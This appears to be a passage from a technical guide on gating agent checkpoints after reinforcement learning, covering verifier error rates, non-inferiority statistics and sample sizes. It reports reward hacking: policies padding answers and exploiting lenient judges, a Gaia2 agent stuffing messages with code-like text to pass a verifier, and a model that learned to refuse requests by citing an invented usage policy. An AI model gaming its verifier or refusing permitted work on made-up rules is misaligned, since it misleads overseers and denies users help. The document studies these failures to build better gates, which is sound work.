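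The exploitation rate is the share of newly awarded credit that is false, so it reflects what training is currently teaching. The overclaim rate measures total false credit. If the judge newly credits 20 criteria out of 1,000 and the panel rejects 13 of them, the exploitation rate is 65%, but those 13 add only 1.3 percentage points to the overclaim rate. A gate needs the overclaim rate. It also needs a rule for split panels, because the identity holds only if the reference gives a single verdict in each case.

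The team then tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of what it had gained. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving and finished at 0.316. Choosing checkpoints by training reward would have meant picking one at or near the end of each run.

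The drop of a quarter is 1.5 points, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The growth in exploitation is better supported because it appeared in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

The panel is not clearly more accurate than the strong judge, despite its models' reputations. Its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100 for agreement with about 3,200 medical verdicts from human experts, while the strong training judge scored 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may therefore have been correct. The experts graded answers by older models, so these scores don't show how accurate the panel is on answers from a policy trained to earn credit from a judge.

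*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation between two judges. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 20 times the price, was the "gold" judge. Every 20 steps, both judges graded answers to questions from a different source than the training set. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

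Their verdicts at step 600 give the identity some real numbers, counted over criteria instead of episodes. On medical questions, the training judge passed 87.7% of criteria and the gold judge 48.7%, with 41.5% overclaims and 2.5% underclaims:

$$48.7 + 41.5 - 2.5 = 87.7$$

Another policy was trained with a random half of each rubric's criteria left out at every step. The gold judge passed 52.3% of its criteria and the training judge passed 87.1%, with 37.9% overclaims and 3.1% underclaims. The two judges therefore ranked the two policies in opposite orders.

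Yang and colleagues propose this random omission, the "dropout" of the title, as a remedy. A shortcut that satisfies a single criterion becomes less reliable because that criterion may be omitted. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average gold score late in training was 2 points higher with dropout on medical questions and 7 points higher on science. The medical benefit is uncertain, since for a 4-billion-parameter model, one run with half the criteria omitted averaged 26.2% and another 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout.

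### Could biased judges produce the gap?

The gold judge makes mistakes too, so the gap could reflect its biases. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias cannot explain the pattern. If the gold judge were always 10 points too harsh, its whole curve would be 10 points lower, with the same shape. They ignore the size of the gap and look for one curve falling while the other rises.

The argument also works if each judge has fixed error rates instead of a fixed offset. By the formula for $M$ above, both scores would rise and fall with true quality. One could move faster than the other, so a widening gap alone isn't proof, but they couldn't move in opposite directions.

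It fails if a judge's bias depends on the style of the answer. In this invented example, plain and heavily formatted answers are equally good:

| | Plain answers | Formatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria truly met | 50% | 50% |
| Passed by the training judge | 55% | 75% |
| Passed by the gold judge | 50% | 35% |

Suppose formatted answers grow from 10% to 90% of the policy's output, while answer quality and both judges' grading stay the same. The training judge's score still rises from 57% to 73%, and the gold judge's falls from 48.5% to 36.5%.

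Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't exclude such a bias, but they offer other evidence of a real decline. Late in training, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit. Answers full of placeholders are worse for readers, so hacking is the more likely explanation. But the change in style is large enough to affect a judge's accuracy, so the gold score may exaggerate the decline.

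One way to separate the two would be to rewrite the late answers in plain prose without changing their content, then grade them again. If the gold score recovered, style would explain much of its fall. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar experiment with a model that scored individual reasoning steps. After a policy had trained against that model, rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of the gain in reward.

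### Testing the verifier

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that found a flaw in its verifier. Gaia2 is a set of tasks in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. Its verifier checks every action that changes something against a human-written list of required actions. It requires an exact match for items such as email identifiers and uses a language model to judge free text.

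Search tasks require only one such action, the final message to the user. When the team trained an agent with this verifier as the reward, the agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complex code-like text. The judge passed one message that contained long chains of template commands for counting calendar events but never named the contact the user had asked about. The team added a general check on message style, which stopped this exploit and prevented further hacking in its follow-up experiments.

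The team then tested the verifier in two ways. First, they altered correct action sequences in ways known either to preserve or to break their correctness, and checked the verdicts. These tests are quick to repeat after every change, but they only catch errors that somebody thought of, so the team also had people label 450 recorded runs by agents built on various models.

| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
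|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Full Gaia2 verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Precision is the share of passed runs that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that passed. Precision, recall and the agreement rates together imply that about a third of the runs succeeded. The judge alone would have had an overclaim rate of roughly 23% and an underclaim rate of about 5%, and would have reported success in about half the runs. The full verifier's overclaim and underclaim rates are about 0.3% and 2%.

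Those results are good for ordinary agents, but an agent trained against the verifier may produce outputs that the 450 runs don't contain, as the code-like messages showed. Wan and colleagues likewise argue that, for robots, a verifier's accuracy figure applies only to the kind of episode it was measured on. They cite a verifier whose accuracy differed by eight points between recorded video and model-generated video of the same tasks. A gate should therefore validate its verifiers on episodes from the candidate.

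### When a cheap verifier is good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained small models on medical, legal and financial rubrics using a dozen judges, and had three expensive "golden" judges grade the results. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, was the best value. Policies trained with it scored on average 1 point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison, and its grading cost 98.8% less than the golden judges'.

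Agreement with the golden judges poorly predicted which training judge would work best. On one mix of medical questions, GPT-OSS-20B had a higher agreement score than Grok 4.20 (0.81 versus 0.71) but produced a policy that scored lower (0.37 versus 0.46). Part of the reason may be that GRPO only compares answers to the same question, so a judge that is equally lenient towards all of them can still rank them correctly.

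With the weakest judge, the smallest policy's answers shrank to about one token, and its score on hard medical questions fell from 0.08 before training to 0.03. Training with Qwen3 8B, a judge with moderate agreement, left all three sizes of policy well below their starting scores, and the team couldn't determine why.

These findings are compatible with the separating scores described above, because the studies asked different questions and covered different errors.

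| Study | Errors covered | Checked on the trained policy's outputs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Natural errors of a weak and a strong judge | Yes, throughout training | Exploitation grew with the weak judge |
| Yang and colleagues | Natural errors of one cheap judge | Yes, every 20 steps | Gold score peaked, then fell |
| Froger and colleagues | An exploitable flaw in judging free text | Yes, when the exploit appeared | Agent earned false passes until a fix |
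| Plesner and colleagues | Natural errors of 12 judges | No, only on a fixed set of answers | Several cheap judges trained good policies |

Plesner and colleagues asked whether a cheap judge can train a better policy, and it often can. Even the policy that lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench still scored well above its starting point. But a gate has to decide whether a particular measured improvement is real, and a verifier that is good enough for training can be too lenient for that decision.

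The length of training may also matter. Plesner and colleagues' medical runs lasted about 100 steps, while the declines in the other two rubric studies began after step 200. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because Plesner and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high as Yang and colleagues did, but they don't claim that their results extend to longer runs. They also did no dedicated test for reward hacking. In their legal and financial runs, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the limit of 5,000. The added text could be useful detail or padding that the judges rewarded.

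### Errors that both verifiers make

If both verifiers pass the same bad episode, it counts as an agreed success. $O$ and $U$ don't change, and $M$ and $R$ are both too high.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a large one, GPT-OSS-120B, and then trained policies against the small judges. With judges that scored immediately, the familiar gap appeared, with the training score rising while the large judge's score fell. With judges that reasoned before scoring, both scores rose, so training appeared to succeed.

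One of the trained models had learned to refuse requests. Its answers cited an invented usage policy that the user's instruction supposedly broke, and included an assessment praising the refusal. The large judge gave these answers high scores. GPT-4.1, a third judge not used in training, rated the model's creative writing above a much stronger model's about 90% of the time. Comparing any two of these judges would have revealed little, but a person reading a few of the answers would have seen the problem.

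Adding judges helps less when they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models provided only about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item in the whole test.

Verifiers can also share an error because they apply the same faulty standard. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including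 something, and little penalised errors or padding.

A reference verifier is therefore more useful if it relies on different evidence from the training verifier. A second proof checker given the same loose specifications would also have passed Tan's constant programs. Running those programs on examples with known answers would have exposed many of them.

### Checking a sample by hand

To estimate shared errors, a team needs people to check some of the episodes on which the verifiers agree. Reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal these errors, because verifiers that make the same error give the same verdict.

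The team can sort the episodes into four groups by their pair of verdicts and draw a random sample from each. If $s_g$ is group $g$'s share of all episodes and $h_g$ is the share of its sample that reviewers judge correct, the estimate of true success is

$$\hat{T} = \sum_g s_g h_g$$

Here is the calculation for the two checkpoints from the first example, with invented audit results:

| Verdicts | Incumbent's episodes | Correct on review | Candidate's episodes | Correct on review |
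|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 46% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Overclaim | 4% | 25% | 8% | 25% |
| Underclaim | 4% | 75% | 0% | – |
| Both reject | 46% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| **Estimated true success** | **50%** | | **47%** | |

The candidate gained 8 points under the training verifier and showed no change under the reference verifier, but it lost 3 points in the audit. The audit result is lower mainly because a tenth of the candidate's episodes that both verifiers passed were wrong.

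The audit also catches cases where only the reference verifier is wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison of two test suites for short programs, in which the original suite passed 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those 15.3% were wrong. Without the inspection, a gate would have counted the correct programs as overclaims.

Reviewers should not know which checkpoint produced an episode or what the verifiers decided. In a spot check by Plesner and colleagues, two experts reviewed 50 verdicts by one of the golden judges and found no errors. The experts apparently checked the judge's answers instead of grading independently, which makes a plausible mistake easier to miss. Even with no errors found in 50 verdicts, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%.

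Reviewers also need the records of how the agent reached its answer, to catch cases like the copied billing results.

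## Turning five measures into one decision

Each measure gives one number for the incumbent and one for the candidate, both from a limited sample of episodes. The two numbers will usually differ a little even if the checkpoints are equally good. The gate needs a rule that allows for this sampling error and combines the five comparisons into one decision on whether to accept the candidate.

### The rule

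Let $\Delta_S$ be the candidate's true gain in held-out success and $\Delta_k$ its true increase in guardrail $k$, where "true" means the value that an unlimited number of episodes would give. A sample yields an estimate $\hat\Delta$ and a standard error $SE$, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. One-sided 95% confidence bounds are then

$$L_S = \hat\Delta_S - 1.645\,SE_S \qquad U_k = \hat\Delta_k + 1.645\,SE_k$$

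The gate accepts the candidate only if

$$L_S > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad U_k < m_k \ \text{ for every guardrail } k$$

where $m_k$ is the guardrail's non-inferiority margin. These invented results show the rule at work, in percentage points:

| Measure | Change | Standard error | Bound | Required | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out success | +4.0 | 1.2 | +2.0 | above 0 | Yes |
| Episodes with an invalid action | +0.4 | 0.6 | +1.4 | below 2 | Yes |
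| Episodes with a loop | +0.9 | 0.8 | +2.2 | below 2 | No |
| Timeouts without a solution | −0.5 | 0.7 | +0.7 | below 3 | Yes |
| Verifier disagreement | +0.2 | 0.9 | +1.7 | below 2 | Yes |

The incumbent stays because the data are compatible with a 2.2-point increase in loops, even though the measured increase is well inside the margin.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes nearly the same rule for agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools or memory. Lonkar would call this result inconclusive, since the data don't show that loops rose by more than 2 points either. Inconclusive and rejected candidates both leave the incumbent in place, but the log should distinguish them, because an inconclusive candidate may only need a larger test, while a rejected one needs more work. The team may collect more episodes only if it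 planned for that in advance. The release gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) also handles missing data usefully, by counting any unmeasured check as failed.

### Why "no significant increase" is not enough

If the gate instead accepted the candidate unless some guardrail had risen significantly, a team could pass it by testing less. Suppose the incumbent makes an invalid action in 5 of 100 episodes and the candidate in 9 of 100. The increase is 4 points with a standard error of 3.6, which is not statistically significant. But the upper bound on the increase is almost 10 points, so the rate could have nearly tripled. With only 20 episodes per checkpoint, even larger increases would not be significant.

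*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares three gates in simulation. The candidate was slightly worse than allowed on one of 32 groups of 512 test cases. A gate that rejected candidates only for statistically significant harm released it in 99.7% of trials. A gate that compared the measured change with the tolerance, ignoring sampling error, released it in 41%, and one that required evidence of non-inferiority released it in 2.6%.

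The candidate in that simulation exceeded the tolerance by only 10% (0.022 against 0.02), so releasing it would have done little damage. But the same paper also has an example with a larger harm, a drop of 0.20 where the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A test that blocks release only when the harm is statistically significant still releases that model 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority test.

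Correcting for multiple tests made the harm-seeking gate more lenient. It released the bad candidate in 93% of trials with a single group and in 99.7% with 32 groups. The usual correction requires stronger evidence before any one result counts as significant, and this gate blocked a candidate only when the evidence of harm was significant.

Published gates often use the measured change alone. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a "non-inferiority guard" that accepts a simplified agent if its score is no more than a set tolerance below the current agent's, but the formula has no confidence bound. *The Frontier Must Grow* uses a significance test for improvement, then allows measured accuracy on older tests to fall by up to 5 points. If a candidate's true decline equals the tolerance, a rule like this passes it about half the time. In simulations with 20 to 200 test items, *AGO AI Quality Gate*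 (2026) found that such a rule promoted 29% to 42% of candidates that had become worse. The paper's own Bayesian gate still promoted 22% to 35%, so a better formula only partly makes up for a small test.

### Choosing the margins

A guardrail that allows no increase at all has a margin of zero, and almost no candidate can pass it. If the candidate's true rate equals the incumbent's, the upper bound on the difference falls below zero only 5% of the time. Four independent guardrails would all pass about six times in a million. "Held fixed" therefore has to mean "not raised by more than a tolerable amount".

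*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from practice. Its gate for agents that review credit cases allows a new version to fail up to 0.5% of the cases the old version got right. The tolerance is above zero because random variation between runs can turn a correct answer into a wrong one after any change.

The margin should be based on how much harm an extra failure does, and set before anyone sees the candidate's results. It also has to suit the starting rate, because an increase of two percentage points means 40% more invalid episodes if the rate starts at 5%, but eleven times as many if it starts at 0.2%.

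The limit on forbidden calls is hard to verify because its margin should be close to zero. If a checkpoint makes no forbidden call in $n$ episodes, the upper 95% bound on its true rate is still about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean episodes. Lonkar treats tool permissions and data access as separate pass-or-fail requirements that no task score can offset, and prefers fixed checks to statistical ones for them. The gate still counts the attempts that these checks block.

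A margin can also be too wide. If the loop rate rises by 1 point, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the candidate passes a 2-point margin even though it is clearly worse on this measure. Whoever approves the release should know when this happens.

### Five tests, each at the full error level

Statisticians usually tighten each test when they run several. If passing any one of five tests were enough for acceptance, testing each at 5% would accept a worthless candidate 23% of the time ($1 - 0.95^5$). The standard remedy would be to test each at 1%.

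The gate requires a candidate to pass all five tests, so it doesn't need that remedy. Suppose the candidate loops too often. The gate can accept it only if the loop test passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other four tests can only add ways to reject it. The same argument holds whichever condition the candidate violates, and whether or not the measures are correlated.

This is the *intersection-union test*. Berger's *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (technical report 1980, journal article 1982) illustrates it with a buyer who accepts a batch of upholstery fabric only if it passes separate tests for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. Berger proved that if each test has an error rate of 5%, so does the whole procedure. The worst case is a product that barely fails one standard and easily meets all the others. A product that fails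 several is much more likely to be rejected. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) notes that with two independent tests and two real failures, the chance of a wrong acceptance falls to $0.05^2$, or 0.25%.

*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions that researchers may loosen the individual tests to make up for the procedure's low power. That is risky for an acceptance gate, because a policy that has learned one exploit while improving at everything else is Berger's worst case. Testing at 10% would let such a policy through up to 10% of the time.

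Even if the gate accepts only 5% of bad candidates, they can make up a much larger share of the candidates it accepts. Suppose a team submits 10 good candidates and 90 that each barely violate one condition. If the gate accepts 59% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, it accepts 5.9 good and 4.5 bad on average, so 43% of the accepted candidates are bad. If it accepted 90% of the good ones, that share would fall to 33%.

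### Why good candidates fail

The 59% comes from the cost of requiring everything at once. A test's *power* is its chance of passing a candidate that deserves to pass. If five independent tests each have 90% power, all five pass only

$$0.9^5 = 0.59$$

of the time, and a good candidate fails two times in five.

In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) work out the correction for Spotify, which uses randomised experiments to decide whether to release product changes. Their basic rule releases a change if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior. For example, a change meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as a guardrail. The gate uses the same rule with a single success metric.

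They show that the guardrails need no correction to the 5% error level. (A team with several success metrics does have to divide the 5% among them, because any one of those is enough.) The correction belongs on the power instead. If the whole decision may miss a good change with probability $\beta$, and there are $G$ guardrails, each test may miss with probability

$$\frac{\beta}{G+1}$$

For 90% power overall with four guardrails, each test therefore needs 98%. This guarantee holds however the measures are correlated.

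One of Spotify's simulations used five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent. Without correcting for the number of tests, the company's full rule approved 26% of good changes. Dividing the 5% error level among all ten metrics, as many teams would, raised this to only 32%. The proposed correction raised it to 86% but required larger samples.

That full rule also blocks any change that makes a metric significantly worse, even within its margin, which protects against margins that are too wide. It includes checks on the experiment itself, for instance testing whether the two groups have the expected sizes. A gate for agents could similarly check whether infrastructure faults removed more episodes from one checkpoint than from the other.

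### How many episodes?

For a guardrail measured as a share of episodes, with rate $p$ for both checkpoints and margin $m$, the number of independent episodes per checkpoint is about

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, and $z_\beta$ is 1.282 for 90% power or 2.054 for 98%. If 5% of episodes contain an invalid action and the margin is 2 points, 90% power takes

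$$\frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}035$$

episodes for each checkpoint. The other rates and margins in this table are invented, and the first row uses the same formula with each checkpoint's own success rate.

| Measure | Assumed rate | Gain or margin | Episodes at 90% power | Episodes at 98% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out success | 40%, rising to 45% | 5 points | 1,670 | 2,670 |
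| Invalid episodes | 5% | 2 points | 2,035 | 3,250 |
| Loops | 10% | 2 points | 3,855 | 6,155 |
| Timeouts without a solution | 8% | 3 points | 1,400 | 2,235 |
| Verifier disagreement | 8% | 2 points | 3,150 | 5,035 |

All five measures can use the same episodes, so the team needs only the largest number in the column, not the total. Here that is the 6,155 episodes for the loop guardrail, whose margin is 2 points. Widening the margin to 3 points would cut that number to about 2,735, while narrowing it to 1 point would quadruple the original 6,155.

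The formula also assumes that the candidate's guardrail rates haven't changed. If its true invalid rate is 6% instead of 5%, it is only 1 percentage point inside the margin, and reaching 90% power takes about 8,900 episodes. With a sample size chosen for no change, a candidate whose rate has risen by half the allowed amount will usually fail the test.

Bounds that make fewer assumptions need even more test cases. Zhang and colleagues applied one to small networks that read handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 3 points and 35 to 37 test images per digit. In one experiment, the gate rejected every proposed replacement, even though the replacements were slightly more accurate on average than the incumbents. With 36 images, the bound lies about 41 points below the measured change, so no plausible result could have passed.

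### Why not add the measures up?

A weighted sum needs only one test, which avoids the loss of power. Companies that run product experiments call such a score an overall evaluation criterion. For an agent it might be

$$\text{score} = \text{success} - \text{invalid rate} - \text{loop rate} - \dots$$

If success rises by 10 points and invalid episodes by 8, this score rises by 2 and the candidate wins, but the gate would reject it. With a sum, a large enough gain in success can offset any amount of harm, as grounding offset wrong answers in Verma's reward.

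Different weights would change how much each harm lowers the score, but they would not limit the harm. Schultzberg and colleagues also note that agreeing on the weights takes long research within a company, and that such scores usually leave out measures that don't need to improve but must not get worse.

The gate also produces some odd results. It would reject a candidate that gains 20 points of success but exceeds one margin by a tenth of a point. Any firm limit has this effect, and a team that would gladly accept that trade has set its margin too tight and should widen it before testing the next candidate. Given enough data, the gate would also accept a candidate that gains a tenth of a point while every guardrail worsens by nearly its full margin. An easy fix, which Lonkar uses, is to require the lower bound on the gain to exceed a minimum useful improvement, such as 2 points, instead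 of zero.

### Repeated attempts and paired comparisons

The sample sizes above count independent episodes, and repeated attempts at one task are not independent. A hard task tends to fail every time. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, $m$ attempts at each of $N$ tasks provide about as much information about a checkpoint's success rate as

$$\frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

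independent episodes. With 500 tasks, four attempts each and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 episodes are worth 800. No number of further attempts at those 500 tasks would be worth more than 1,000.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, warns that treating attempts as independent makes the standard error too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the gate used standard errors that small, its intended 5% chance of a false acceptance would become 16% to 26%.

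Comparing the checkpoints task by task solves this problem and usually gains precision too:

1. For each task, average the incumbent's attempts and the candidate's attempts separately.
2. Subtract to get one difference, $d_i$, per task.
3. Average the differences to get the estimate $\bar d$.
4. Calculate the standard error from the spread of the differences:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{N(N-1)}}$$

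Each task counts once, however many attempts it received. If several tasks are variants of one problem or come from the same program, the whole family should count once, as in *The Frontier Must Grow*.

Pairing helps because many tasks are easy for both checkpoints or hard for both, and subtracting their results task by task removes that shared difficulty. Suppose each checkpoint tries 500 tasks once. The incumbent solves 200 and the candidate 225, a gain of 5 points. If the results are treated as separate samples, the gain has a standard error of 3.1 points and a lower bound of −0.1, so the candidate fails.

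If the candidate solved 65 tasks that the incumbent missed, and the incumbent solved 40 that the candidate missed, only those 105 tasks contribute to the difference. The standard error then falls to 2.0 points and the lower bound rises to +1.6, so the candidate passes with the same scores.

Pairing can also reduce the number of tasks the guardrail tests need. For a rare event, the variance of a paired difference is roughly the share of tasks on which the two checkpoints differ. If they differ on 6% of tasks instead of the 9.5% expected by chance, the invalid-episode test needs about 1,285 tasks instead of 2,035. The reduction will be small if invalid actions occur more or less at random.

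*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) instead passes a test case only if every attempt succeeds. This gives one verdict per case and suits users who need reliability, but it discards information about partial success. An agent that improves from zero to four successes in five attempts still fails the case.

### Errors that more data removes, and errors it doesn't

Verma first chose checkpoints of the search agent using about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on the TriviaQA dataset and 41.7% on the Natural Questions dataset, but 55.6% and 35.0% when tested on 500 questions from each. Some neighbouring checkpoints also swapped ranks, although the one Verma considered best still ranked first.

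| Questions | 95% margin of error for one score near 50% |
|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

Drops of 11 and 7 points are well within the error of a 36-question test. Both scores probably fell because Verma had picked a checkpoint that did unusually well on the small test, and the top checkpoint's lead is usually partly luck.

With 500 questions, the ±4.4-point margin applies to one score, while the difference between two independent scores has a margin of ±6.2 points. A 5-point gain can therefore easily fail the gate unless the comparison is paired, as in the example above. Verma concludes that 500 questions can separate checkpoints 5 points apart, but that conclusion relies on the margin for one score.

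Verma's larger test has two sets of results, each with 500 questions per dataset, and the same checkpoint averages 30.8% in one and 23.1% in the other. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 7.7 points, even if each average rested on only 500 questions in total. Verma lists possible causes, including differences in the questions, tool descriptions, answer-reading code or search indexes, but has not identified which is responsible. The best version ranks first in both sets, but a gate that compared scores across the two sets could be wrong by nearly 8 points.

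Lonkar simulated a similar error in the verifier. Each campaign tested ten candidates, about half of which were 10 points worse than the incumbent, and the verifier overstated every candidate's gain by 25 points. A gate that used confidence bounds but relied on this verifier's scores accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. The other three campaigns probably contained no harmful candidates. Raising the sample size from 5,000 to 80,000 per candidate did not help, because it only tightened the bounds around the inflated gain.

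Lonkar's remedy is to run a reference verifier on a separate sample, put an upper bound on how much the training verifier overstates the gain, and subtract that bound from the lower bound. This is the $O - U$ correction with an allowance for its own sampling error. It prevented every harmful acceptance in the simulation, but it required many samples. When the training verifier was unbiased, a gate with 5,000 samples for each purpose accepted only 53% of candidates whose true gain was 25 points, while one with 20,000 accepted them all. The simulation used the noisiest possible scores, so real tests should need fewer samples.

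Small tests can also make a team discard a good model. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) reviews ten checkpoints from a project that used ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to adapt a 7-billion-parameter model to teach computer science in Chinese. A language-model judge compared a new checkpoint with the one in use on 144 open-ended questions, reading each pair of answers in both orders. The new and old checkpoints each won 61 comparisons, the other 22 were indecisive, and the team kept the old checkpoint.

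Zhang and Fan then gave both checkpoints 1,359 multiple-choice questions. The new one scored 70.8% and the old one 67.9%. The new checkpoint correctly answered 124 questions that the old one missed, and missed 85 that the old one got right. A paired test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.008, while an unpaired test on the same scores would give about 0.10.

The judge's test was unlikely to detect an improvement of ordinary size. With 144 questions, it had 80% power only if one model won at least 63% of the decisive comparisons. For a 55% share, its power was about 16%, and reaching 80% would have required 983 questions if a fifth of them were indecisive. Zhang and Fan therefore recommend calculating the smallest detectable difference before interpreting a tie, and their auditing software includes this check.

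But low power may not fully explain this tie. The judge compared open-ended answers, while the multiple-choice test measured factual knowledge. The two checkpoints may write equally good explanations, in which case 983 questions would have produced another tie.

Zhang and Fan also call the new checkpoint "strictly Pareto-superior", meaning better in some respects and worse in none. That claim treats the tie on explanations as proof of equality. With 61 wins out of 122, the lower bound on the new checkpoint's share is about 43%, which is about 7 points below an even split and so outside the gate's 5-point margin. Under the gate's rule, the results show that the new checkpoint is better on knowledge but not that its explanations are no worse.

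### One checkpoint or a training method?

Everything so far concerns two fixed sets of weights, so the uncertainty comes only from the choice of tasks and the randomness of each attempt. If a candidate is good because of a lucky training run, the team can still deploy it, since users will get those exact weights.

A claim about a training *method* needs several training runs. Each whole run counts as one observation and contributes one number per measure.

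Verma applies the sample-size formula to runs:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of final scores across runs that differ only in their random seed, and $\Delta$ is the gain to detect. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, each method needs 16 runs to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and nearly 100 for 2 points. (One table caption in the book calls a 5-point gain defensible with three runs, but the table itself and the formula both require 16.)

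With three runs per method, the smallest gain the test can reliably detect is about 11 points. The true figure is somewhat higher, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

Reducing the spread can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, storing the model's weights at lower precision during training cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduced the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7. Measuring the spread requires separate runs, because checkpoints from one run share the same history and their variation doesn't show how differently another run might turn out.

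A method also has to pass the guardrails across its runs. If it raises average success but one run in five produces a checkpoint that gets stuck in loops, the average loop rate may stay within its margin even though a fifth of the checkpoints are unusable. Each checkpoint therefore still needs its own acceptance test before deployment.

### Margins add up over releases

A candidate that passes becomes the incumbent for the next comparison. Ten releases in a row can therefore each raise the loop rate by 1.5 points and pass a 2-point margin, for a total rise of 15 points.

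Lonkar prevents this by comparing each release's success with the incumbent's, but its guardrails with those of a fixed reference version. Ten successive releases then share a single 2-point allowance. If the reference becomes outdated, the team can replace it after a *bridge test*, which compares the new reference with the old one on fresh episodes and has its own tolerance. With three replacements at 1 point each and a 2-point margin for the current release, the total increase since the original reference is at most 5 points. This limit holds only if every test gave the correct result and the tasks and the definition of a loop stayed the same throughout.

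## Applying the gate to a published training run

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run in enough detail to apply most of the gate to it. The run is part of OpenThoughts-Agent, a project that publishes its data, code and models for training agents. Most of the paper is about choosing examples for agents to imitate, but its appendices report how reinforcement learning changed one agent's success, tool errors and unfinished episodes.

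### The run

The agent is built on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The team first trained it to imitate about 9,400 recorded episodes by a stronger model, and that version is the incumbent here. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on pymethods2test, a set of 5,000 small programming problems. Each problem requires a single Python function, typically about 20 lines long, and comes with automatically generated tests. An episode earned 1 if every test gave the expected result and 0 otherwise.

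At each step the agent attempted 64 problems, eight times each. The algorithm, RLOO, compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem, much as GRPO does. The harness, Terminus-2, lets the agent type commands into a terminal. The run had no effective turn limit, but an episode that exceeded 30 minutes received zero reward. The run lasted 48 steps, or about 46 hours on 24 GPUs.

The candidate is the checkpoint from step 45, which OpenThoughts released as *OpenThinkerAgent-8B-RL*. For the behavioural comparison, the team ran both checkpoints three times on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. This is a stricter test than holding out more pymethods2test problems, because repairing a bug in a real repository is quite different from writing one short function. The harness was the same as in training, so the test doesn't measure how the agent would perform in a different one.

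### Held-out success

Success rose from 19% to 33%, with unfinished episodes counted as failures. Eighteen tasks went from fail to pass, and one went from pass to fail. Treating each task as one paired result gives a net gain of 17 tasks in 100, with a standard error of 4.0 points and a lower bound of about +10, so the candidate passes easily. The bound is approximate because the paper doesn't explain how it classified tasks that an agent solved in only some of its three attempts.

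The size of the gain is less certain. Another table in the paper gives 23.7% before training and 35.7% after on a 100-task subset of the same benchmark, a gain of 12 points. An appendix on reproducibility puts the gain on SWE-bench Verified at only 5.4 points, apparently on all 500 tasks. If about a fifth of those tasks changed result, as in the smaller test, the standard error would be about 2 points and the lower bound about +2, so the candidate would still pass, but by a much smaller margin.

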